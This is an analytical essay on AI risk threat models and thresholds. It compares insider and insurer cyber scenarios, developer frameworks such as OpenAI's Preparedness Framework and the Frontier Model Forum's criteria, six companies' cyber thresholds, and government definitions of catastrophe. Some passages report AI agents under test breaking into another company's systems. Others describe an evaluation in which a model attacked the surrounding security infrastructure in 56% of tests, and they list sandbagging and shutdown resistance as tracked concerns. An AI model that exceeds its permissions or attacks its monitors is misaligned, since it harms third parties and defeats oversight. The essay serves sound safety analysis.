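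*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also recommends that risk thresholds lead evaluators with the same resources to the same conclusion about a model. This is reasonable, but it can conflict with the need for tests to resemble the real threat. Anyone can score a multiple-choice test on network security, but a perfect score may be weak evidence that a model could attack a waterworks. A long exercise against human defenders would be much more realistic, but experts might struggle to agree on what the result meant.

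*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues more broadly that an effective risk threshold must account for how a model's capabilities interact with its environment and with the harm that follows. The threshold in the running example includes part of the environment, the operators' security products, but almost nothing about the harm. The test would count wiping one server as damage whether that interrupted a city's water supply or delayed its water bills. The decision-maker would need a separate estimate of the losses to know how much a result above 10% should worry it.

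### The same threat for an insurer

Much depends on the stakeholder. In an invented example, an insurer that covers 200 electricity and water companies against cyberattacks has to decide how much cover to offer in next year's policies. The AI system and the general threat are the same as before.

An employee who attacks her own company will usually cause one claim, which the insurer can pay from everyone's premiums. The insurer worries much more about simultaneous claims. Suppose each of the 200 companies it insures has an independent 1% chance of losing $10 million during the year. The insurer can expect claims of about $20 million, and the chance that ten or more companies claim is below 1 in 10,000. If there is instead a 1% chance that one attack hits all 200, the expected claims are still $20 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $2 billion. An insider at one company is unlikely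 to cause losses at all 200, but an outsider might do so by finding a weakness in a product they all use.

*System-of-Systems Threat Model* (Bodeau and McCollum, 2018), a report on the financial sector for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws a similar distinction between attackers. An attacker who targets a single institution can be expected to study its systems, staff and suppliers, while one who targets a group of institutions looks for technologies, services or infrastructure that they share. In one of the report's attack patterns, the attacker hits many or all institutions through a shared technology, either at once or in a planned sequence.

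Bodeau and McCollum also recommend the scenario-building method that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, applied to electrical power in 2015. The analyst describes the structure of the sector's network and identifies the attacker's motivation, then uses that motivation to choose which targets and what kind of consequence to consider. The analyst uses data on potential targets to identify the most critical ones, and records of past extreme events to help estimate the economic loss. The insurer could choose its scenario this way, but it would still have to work out which AI capabilities the scenario depends on.

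For the insurer, external reconnaissance is critical again, because outsiders have to find out which companies use the vulnerable product. The other critical capability is adapting one attack to many different networks with little human work. Everything in the insurer's column of the table is invented, including the figures.

| | Decision-maker of Gekker and colleagues | Insurer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
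| Decision | Whether to allow deployment | How much cover to offer |
| Period and area | Next year, one jurisdiction | Next policy year, wherever the insured companies operate |
| Actor | Software developer who works for the operator | Software developer outside the companies |
| Harm of concern | Damage to critical infrastructure | Losses at many companies at once |
| Critical capability | Lateral movement while running malicious code | Finding a shared weakness and adapting one attack to many networks |
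| Kind of capability | Probably a bottleneck | Mainly a means of scaling |
| Threshold | Code that moves laterally and causes damage 10% of the time | Disruption of at least 5 of 20 networks in any one of ten campaigns |
| Test | Code starts inside a network with the security products that operators use | Model starts outside 20 varied networks that share one product, with internet access |

Internet access matters more in the insurer's test because an outsider choosing among 200 companies lacks much of the knowledge an insider may already have. Gekker and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes run models in isolation for safety, which misrepresents attackers who can look things up.

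The insurer also can't use an average success rate like the 10% in the running example. One model might disrupt 2 of the 20 networks in every campaign, while another disrupts all 20 in one campaign out of ten and none in the rest. Both succeed against 10% of networks on average. The first would cause steady claims that the insurer could account for in its premiums, while the second could bankrupt it. The insurer can tell the two apart by counting how many networks are disrupted in each campaign.

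The threshold of five networks is as arbitrary as the 10%, though a real insurer could base it on how many simultaneous claims it could afford to pay. The same AI system could easily exceed one stakeholder's threshold and not the other's. For example, a model that is excellent at lateral movement but needs weeks of human guidance for each new network would worry the decision-maker but be of little concern to the insurer. A general statement that the model is "safe for critical infrastructure" would therefore not help either of them much.

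### A shared threat model for American banks

Few stakeholders would manage to do all this from scratch. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar problem with financial institutions in 2018, so a research centre that MITRE runs for the department developed a set of threat models. Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018) found in *Cyber Threat Modeling* that no existing framework met all the needs of the department's programme. Fox, Arnoth and colleagues (2018) report in *Enhanced Cyber Threat Model for Financial Services Sector (FSS) Institutions* that the review covered 21 models and frameworks and included interviews with executives at 11 large institutions.

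Bodeau and colleagues proposed models at three levels of detail. High-level models describe events in general terms and suit a risk assessment of the whole sector. Detailed models name attack techniques, so that people can test security products against them. Instantiated models add a particular institution's technologies, operating environment and business functions, and the institution can write such a model itself. The centre intended the shared models to supplement institutions' internal models. The shared models could hardly replace the internal ones, because institutions rarely share a model that contains sensitive information about how someone could attack them.

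A companion report, *Enterprise Threat Model Technical Report* (Fox, Arnoth and colleagues, 2018), uses a hypothetical bank to show how the tailoring works. Fox and colleagues explain that any real institution would have to adapt the general models to its own threats, business functions and technical architecture. Their bank has about 300,000 devices on an internal network with very few barriers between its parts, because the bank judged that the risk didn't justify the expense. The bank also allows, and sometimes requires, employees to use their own laptops and phones for work. Fox and colleagues use such facts to identify which of the shared model's threat events apply to which of the bank's functions.

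The reports are about conventional cyberattacks, but the facts also matter for AI. Suppose another bank had divided its network into many separate parts, so that lateral movement was hard there but still easy at the open bank. The open bank would be easier to attack, but AI help with lateral movement might add more risk at the divided bank, where an intruder would need the help. The two banks therefore couldn't use one shared model to judge how much this capability should worry them.

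The work is an encouraging but limited precedent. Its worked case of a hypothetical bank shows that an analyst can tailor a shared model on paper, but not that real banks made better decisions by doing so. Bodeau and McCollum also note that even a well-tailored model of one institution covers only the threats that institution faces directly, including those from its partners and suppliers. Assessing the risk to functions that many institutions perform together, such as processing card payments, requires a separate model of the sector.

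### When an exclusion is convenient

The restriction to insiders makes the running example manageable. Gekker and colleagues assume it without giving a reason, which is fine for an illustration. But the decision-maker could be a company that is eager to deploy its own model and knows the model is good at reconnaissance and poor at lateral movement. The company could ensure that the model stayed below the threshold by declaring an interest only in insiders, and then carry out every later step correctly.

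Bodeau and colleagues borrow a list of questions for judging models from financial model management, including how easily someone can "game" a model to get a specific result. They also list failing to identify whole classes of threats as a risk of depending on a threat model.

Refusing to tailor the threat model would not solve the problem. A company that promised to test for "AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure" would still run some tests and leave out others, and it could decide what the phrase meant after seeing the results. If it wrote down a specific scenario first, it would have to commit to a meaning before testing. Trying to include everything also has drawbacks. Bodeau and colleagues warn that analysts waste effort, and may get distracted, when a framework requires them to describe aspects of a threat that don't matter for their purpose.

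A better remedy is to record each exclusion with its reason. Fox and colleagues did this in their enhanced model for banks, where they assume that a bank does all its computing in its own facilities and doesn't use cloud services shared with other customers. They explain in a footnote that an initial survey of institutions in late 2015 had not indicated widespread use of such services, but that they included some cloud threats because use might grow. A bank that had since moved to the cloud could see immediately that the model no longer fitted, and why. Fox and colleagues also call the model a snapshot and advise later users to check its sources for new attack methods.

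They are less careful in a table in the same report, where they assume that the bank uses no open-source software and no systems past their end of life, but footnote neither assumption. A bank that uses open-source software can still see that the first assumption doesn't fit, but it can't tell whether it was based on evidence or made for convenience.

Recorded reasons for excluding a threat work best when they are facts that anyone can check, such as whether a state has nuclear plants. A decision-maker's statement that it is concerned only with insiders can't be checked this way, because it describes the decision-maker's interests. In such cases it would be more useful to record who else is dealing with the excluded threat. For example, the hypothetical bank's threat model leaves out the bank's dependence on electricity. Bodeau and McCollum list an attack on the electricity supply among the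 ways to disrupt many institutions, so the set still includes the threat.

The decision-maker and the insurer have no such arrangement. The decision-maker excludes outsiders, and the insurer excludes losses at a single company, so neither assessment covers an outsider who uses the AI system to cause a disaster at one waterworks. Both exclusions are defensible, and a reviewer who saw only one record would probably find nothing wrong with it. She would have to compare the two, but the organisations may not want to let her, because an attacker could use a list of excluded threats to find gaps. A regulator or an auditor with a duty of confidentiality could perhaps make the comparison.

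An assessor can't record a reason for excluding a threat she never thought of. She can reduce this problem by marking every entry in a threat catalogue as kept or dropped, though she will still miss whatever the catalogue misses. The reviewer should see the marked list before the tests begin, because once the results are in, a company whose model stayed below the threshold has reason to resist adding a scenario, and a critic who dislikes the result may demand one for that reason alone.

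## How AI developers choose and word their threat models

AI developers leave most of the harm AI could do out of their strictest safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum and some of its members publish the criteria they use, so readers can check which criterion an excluded threat failed. This makes their reasons easier to check than those of a decision-maker who simply declares an interest in insider threats.

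### Criteria for inclusion

The Frontier Model Forum looks for four features: marginal risk, severity, credibility, and speed or irreversibility. A model might add marginal risk by giving unskilled people an ability that only well-resourced states had before, or by creating a new kind of risk. The Forum has no standard figure for severity. A credible pathway to harm may still be unlikely, and the Forum concedes that developers have little evidence about such pathways and must avoid becoming too speculative. Speed or irreversibility covers harm that comes with little warning or that nobody can undo. For such harm, it would be too late for a company to tighten its ordinary rules after a first bad incident.

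OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria, which the company introduced in April 2025:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm
- measurable: evaluators can test for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage
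- net new: the threat actor could not have done this, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly stop it once it has begun

If a capability creates a risk that meets all five criteria, OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category". It then sets thresholds, tests new models against them and prepares safeguards in advance. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability that doesn't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become a "Research Category", for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests but sets no threshold. Research Categories include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown.

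Four of the five criteria closely resemble the Forum's. The addition, measurability, concerns the state of testing rather than the size of the danger. For example, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category in 2025, partly because a builder would need fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise. Those are reasons to think that AI adds little risk. But OpenAI also argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which would be just as true if the risk were enormous. The criterion can be defended on practical grounds, since a threshold that nobody can test for would never lead to any action. But it means that a capability's absence from the Tracked Categories is weak evidence that it is safe.

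OpenAI's severity criterion excludes some events that others count as catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum lists NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, among the past catastrophes from which companies can derive their worst cases. Estimates of its cost are usually around $10 billion. An AI-enabled repeat would therefore not meet OpenAI's criterion, which requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI explains that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safeguards deal with smaller harms. A finding of "no severe risk" in OpenAI's sense therefore does not rule out serious losses for an insurer or a hospital.

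OpenAI made a good choice in using 2021 as the baseline for its "net new" comparison. Because the date is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise with each release, so OpenAI can't excuse a new model by saying that last year's models were nearly as dangerous.

The fixed date governs which risks OpenAI tracks. A separate clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole split AI safety experts, and noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The clause is stricter than a simple right to match competitors, because OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition alone doesn't guarantee much, because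 safeguards can be better than a reckless competitor's and still be poor. Most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a category for persuasion. At the Critical level, a model could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company removed the category in April 2025, saying that many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion does not fit the new criteria, which rely on a specific definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through measures including its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence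 operations.

OpenAI didn't publish a judgment on each criterion, but one can be attempted. A plausible pathway exists, since mass manipulation could contribute to a riot or a war. Persuasion is at least partly measurable, because Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for it. Governments have long spread propaganda, but AI persuasion might still count as "net new" because OpenAI's criterion takes cost into account, and holding a separate conversation with each of ten million voters would once have required a huge staff. A campaign may take months to do harm, but the harm might be irreversible if an election it swung can't be rerun.

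Persuasion most clearly fails on severity, which OpenAI measures by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Manipulation that decided an election might cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss, in which case it would not count as severe, however likely it was. Common units make threats easier to compare, but a voter could reasonably regard the loss of a fair election as a very serious harm, and OpenAI's units do not capture it.

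OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion looks less consistent when compared with its treatment of self-improvement. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving each of OpenAI's researchers a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, the company makes generational advances in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Neither definition includes a victim. The worry is that faster research would produce new dangers before anyone could identify or control them, so the deaths or losses would be indirect, coming through other capabilities, as harm from persuasion often would be too. OpenAI could answer that a runaway acceleration is harder to reverse than a propaganda campaign, which is plausible, but that argument concerns reversibility rather than severity.

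Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points to the old Critical level, which described a system that could convince almost anyone of almost anything. Teaching people to recognise fake videos and labelling AI-generated content would not help much against such a system. Mowshowitz also reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended restoring persuasion as at least a Research Category. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the recommendation is sensible and exposes the weakest part of OpenAI's case. The need for a social response is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's safeguards would be enough, but it doesn't justify ceasing to measure how persuasive the models are. OpenAI kept nuclear risk as a Research Category, even though that risk also depends on governments.

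Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the expected result. The two developers had access to much the same research but disagreed about whether manipulation belongs among the gravest risks.

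OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. A repeat of NotPetya could easily meet this bar. OpenAI thus applies two definitions of severe harm to the same models, though OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

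The return had a limited effect. OpenAI set three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. This preference has some merit, because a message from an influence operation may look harmless on its own, while a thousand accounts asking for variants of it are easier to notice. However, such monitoring works only while OpenAI runs the model and can see the accounts, and it reveals a new level of persuasive ability only after people are already using the model.

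Where a company puts a rule can also affect whether a model is released. OpenAI's policy is not to release a model that reaches a High threshold in a Tracked Category until there are sufficient safeguards. The Model Spec describes how models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. A model can therefore be on the market even if it does not fully meet the Model Spec's standards on persuasion.

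### What six cyber thresholds cover

All members of the Frontier Model Forum include cyberattacks in their threat models, but they word their thresholds differently. The table condenses the thresholds of six members, which the Forum collected as they stood in January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, so its row gives the earlier wording. OpenAI repeated its Critical threshold in the same terms in September. The last column is an interpretation of what each threshold would miss. A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

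| Developer and level | Attacker | What the AI must do | Target | What the wording may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyber offence | Enable the attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not stated | Large-scale attacks that use known flaws |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Not stated | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated | Simple attacks in very large numbers |
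| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not stated | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated | Little, but it names no ability to test |
| Meta, three outcomes | Not stated | Take over a network from start to finish; exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; cause widespread losses through long scams | Well-protected company network; popular, secure software; people and companies | Help to intruders who still direct the attack |
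| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure | Help to experts |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Help the novice find and exploit major flaws, or enable the expert to use novel strategies | Hardened, in the expert's case | Experts who do more of what they already do |
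| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including through automation | Reasonably hardened, for attacks from start to finish | Help with a single, unusual attack |
| OpenAI, Critical | None needed beyond someone to set a goal | Develop working zero-day exploits unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Attacks that still need human guidance |

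An invented case shows how much the wording matters. An experienced ransomware gang attacks two companies a month. With a new model's help it attacks six, although its members still direct every attack and use no new methods. The model doesn't meet Meta's first two outcomes, because people still direct the attacks. Amazon's threshold and Microsoft's High level don't apply because the gang is already skilled, and Microsoft's Critical level doesn't apply because the gang's methods aren't new. Anthropic's earlier wording probably covers the case, since the model has significantly enhanced the attacks. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the assessor would have to decide whether four more attacks a month amount to severe harm, which requires estimating risk as well as testing capability.

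OpenAI's High level is the hardest to apply to the gang. It refers to removing bottlenecks, "including by automating" operations, and it's unclear whether automation is an example or a requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, treats it as a requirement and warns that AI may greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. If automation is only an example, the model has already reached the High level. The difference matters because OpenAI would need strong safeguards before releasing a model at that level.

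The gang is also one of the highly skilled attackers that developers' thresholds tend to neglect. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such attackers may pay more attention to international norms, which could be true of some intelligence services but hardly of criminals. Microsoft is a partial exception because its Critical level explicitly mentions an expert. Thresholds that name no attacker don't exclude experts either, so any neglect would come later, when evaluators decide which attackers' difficulties to design the test around.

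Several thresholds depend on how well defended the target is. This is reasonable up to a point, because a model that can only defeat abandoned software poses little danger to a bank. But a small waterworks may run old equipment that nobody has updated for years. A model that could shut down hundreds of such plants but could not get into a fully updated company network would fall short of Meta's first outcome and OpenAI's Critical level. The Forum adds that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. Best practice will also change, so a model could fall below a threshold simply because defences had improved, which is sensible if the most vulnerable operators improve too.

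Meta's third outcome, large-scale fraud, appears in no other company's threshold. An AI system could commit this fraud without breaking into anything, for example by phoning pensioners and persuading them to hand over their savings. Meta can include this kind of persuasion because the losses are financial. Someone who wanted OpenAI to consider persuasion again might do better to start with fraud than with elections, though the losses would still have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to meet OpenAI's threshold.

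Even one company can word the same threshold in two ways. The High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not specify an attacker, but the corresponding tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document, refers to substantial uplift for "small organizations". An evaluator working from the *Frontier Governance Framework* would test how much a small group gained from the model, while one working from the *Preparedness Framework* might test the model on its own.

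### Deciding that a model is Critical

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its wording of the Critical cyber threshold to an unreleased model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Less than seventeen months earlier, the critic of the 2025 framework had described this threshold as extremely high. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High only in February 2026.

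The evidence came from several tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In further assessments led by specialists, it broke out of a hardened browser's protected environment and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

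These results are impressive, but they don't by themselves settle whether the model has reached the threshold as OpenAI worded it. The first of the two ways to reach Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples concern browsers and one operating system. OpenAI had to infer from these that Astra could also exploit many other systems, though it may have had unpublished evidence for this. The inference is reasonable, since browsers are among the best-defended software. But a company that wanted to release a model quickly could have argued, just as faithfully to the wording, that two kinds of product are not "many". Gekker and colleagues wanted experts to be able to agree on whether a model has exceeded a threshold, and "many" makes this difficult.

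OpenAI took the stricter view even though this delayed parts of Astra's development and release. That decision is evidence that a loosely worded threshold can still restrain a developer, but it is weaker evidence of how the same wording would work at a company under more financial pressure.

After making the designation, OpenAI planned for two pathways to severe cyber harm. In one, malicious people use Astra to attack well-protected systems. In the other, Astra takes unauthorised actions without any malicious user, which could happen inside OpenAI before release. Refusing harmful requests and limiting who gets the advanced cyber abilities protect against malicious users. Protecting against unauthorised actions requires training the model to stay within its permissions and using monitors that can stop it if it doesn't.

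The 2025 framework already provided for safeguards against a misaligned model, so the second pathway was not new. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI revised some of its assumptions about where such harm could arise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training run and evaluation in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all of these for its more capable models. In threat-scenario terms, the company had partly misjudged the setting, because the harm could occur during an evaluation meant to measure the danger.

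OpenAI also turned the incident into a slightly unusual capability evaluation that tests what a model tries to do rather than what it can do. Evaluators gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging for the scenario that had just occurred, but it is weaker evidence about other scenarios, because OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and a model could avoid this shortcut but find another.

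### A framework that its models overtook

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI paused some of the training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and continued smaller work under stricter controls.

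Whether this was a halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the safeguards. In August the company published new requirements for isolating models from the internet, monitoring them and responding to alerts. If these count as the missing standard, OpenAI could resume development once it had met them. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped development entirely until it had added the standard to the framework itself. OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under the framework. Outsiders can't easily dispute this because the 2025 text contains no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

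By 18 August, OpenAI had decided that the framework itself needed to change. It called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", covers safeguards across both training and deployment, and reflects the environments in which future models would operate. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a wider tightening of its standards, not just as a reaction to the summer's breach.

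A new version of the 2025 text had apparently not appeared by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes practices that go further than that text. The company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. It is better for a company's practice to exceed its published rules than to fall short of them, but the difference makes it harder for outsiders to tell which commitments are permanent.

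OpenAI's leaders have proposed a threshold that would make almost no use of threat models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared capability limits for all companies. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level. The level would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations.

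Such a limit names no attacker, target or kind of harm, so nobody could manipulate it by choosing a convenient scenario. It might also catch dangers that nobody had thought of. But the number doesn't indicate which safeguards are needed. A model that predicts text extremely well could be dangerous because it helps with pathogens, because it hacks, or because people can no longer monitor it. The proposal partly addresses this by focusing the first limit on the ability to monitor models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

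### How much to publish

OpenAI publishes the conclusions of its threat modeling but keeps most of the reasoning behind them private. For each Tracked Category, its framework gives the thresholds, a short description of the harm and some guidelines for safeguards. For biological weapons, the High level concerns a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, which partly specifies who the amateur is. The framework doesn't state how many such people might try, how likely they are to succeed without AI, or how much a model would have to improve their chances.

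Outsiders have also had little chance to check the judgments in between. The internal group that approves OpenAI's threat models may ask independent experts about the evidence it receives, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI may also redact or summarise the test results it publishes.

Some of the secrecy has a good reason. OpenAI has disclosed that its biological evaluations cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. If it also published where most attempts fail and what kind of help makes the difference, attackers would learn where to concentrate. But reviewers need the same information to judge whether the company is testing the right step.

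Much of a threat model is less dangerous to publish than operational detail. A company could disclose the type of attacker it has in mind, the scale of harm, the baseline and its reasons for dropping a category without explaining how to cause the harm. People were able to argue over persuasion because OpenAI published its criteria and its reason for dropping the category, and neither side needed operational detail. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises companies to state the assumptions in their cyber threat models, including the attacker's skills and resources and which vulnerabilities are in scope.

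Computer security has a convention that works fairly well for details that are dangerous to publish. Researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maintainers, and publish the details once there is a fix. OpenAI was following this convention when it began reporting the two zero-days from Astra's test to the maintainers. The convention is much harder to apply to biology, where the weak point may be a laboratory technique that no one can patch. A developer could still show the full pathway to a few reviewers with the right expertise and security clearance, and publish the reviewers' conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers, so it would matter a good deal who had chosen them and whether they were free to disagree publicly.

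## How governments, insurers and AI users set different priorities

A developer can keep most of its threat modelling private, but a legislature that regulates severe AI risks has to publish its definition of "severe". Governments share the aim of protecting the public, but the number of deaths they require for a risk to count as severe varies by a factor of twenty, and some definitions set no number.

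### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The British government's National Risk Register compares dangers of every kind, from floods to terrorist attacks. In the 2023 edition, an event is "catastrophic", the highest of five impact levels, if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or at least tens of billions of pounds in economic losses. Officials judged the likelihood of malicious events over the next two years and of other events over the next five. They need a common scale because they are dividing emergency planning among very different dangers.

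California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, sets a much lower bar. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

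These routes can matter more than the numbers. The ransomware gang in the earlier comparison of developers' thresholds directs all its attacks itself, so even a $2 billion attack would fall outside the definition. The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across many smaller incidents. Ten thousand AI-assisted frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion in total, but each one would be far below the limit.

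A low bar makes sense for a law like California's, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic has since proposed a federal bill with the same figures. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports that the bill counts death or serious injury, while the Tom's Hardware headline, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, mentions only deaths. An attack on a hospital that seriously injured 60 patients but killed none would meet the threshold Kyrylenko describes but not the one in the headline. The exact wording would matter more in this bill than in California's law because, according to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model.

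Casualty figures are a poor guide to which incidents a company must report, because the most informative incidents may hurt nobody. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report such an incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI identifies risks by type rather than by number of casualties. Its four specified systemic risks are CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which draws mainly on the Code, defines a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to people's health and security, their fundamental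 rights or society as a whole.

Fundamental rights are not measured in deaths or dollars, which helps explain why manipulation is on this list despite failing OpenAI's severity criterion. The drawback is vagueness, because two assessors can usually agree on whether a scenario involves more than 50 deaths but may well disagree on whether distorting one election campaign is "large-scale". The developer then has to decide, and OpenAI's choice to set no capability tiers for manipulation suggests that a developer may commit to little.

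British MPs also want something more specific to AI than the National Risk Register. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. That is a sensible place to start, because another of the gaps is the power to stop a model, and an official with that power would need to know what to prevent.

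### Hazard levels set by the government

American federal guidance has mostly let developers choose which threats to consider. In its draft guidance on misuse, revised in January 2025, the standards institute NIST recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model and manage that risk before deployment.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes giving much of this work to the government. It names no author or organisation, which is a weakness in a proposal about who defines danger, because readers can't check what interest its writers have in the answer.

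Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would then work inside the companies and check whether the safeguards matched the risk.

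Under such a scheme, agencies with both access to the models and intelligence about attackers could write better scenarios than companies or governments could separately. Two companies with equally dangerous models would also need equally strong safeguards, which the current mix of company thresholds doesn't guarantee.

The comparison with biosafety is less helpful than it looks, though. A laboratory can look up a pathogen's level because the pathogen is much the same in every laboratory, whereas the danger from an AI model depends on which tools it can use, who has access to it and whether anyone can download its weights. The agencies could assign a level to each combination of model and setting, but that would require the threat scenarios that the hazard scale was supposed to simplify.

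Six months is also very little time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises another policy blueprint for relying on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. A hazard scale that covers loss of control would have the same problem.

The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. This limit would protect companies from political interference, but a model could then be excellent at manipulating voters without reaching any hazard level.

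### Losses that arrive together

An insurer protects its ability to pay claims. Like the invented insurer of 200 utilities, it can cope with steady losses much more easily than with simultaneous ones. For years, the American government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks to find out how large the simultaneous losses might be.

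The terrorism exercise grew out of the attacks of September 2001, after which many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress created a programme under which the government pays part of the insured losses from a very large attack. The Treasury therefore has a direct interest in what such an attack would cost, and it collects data from insurers to find out.

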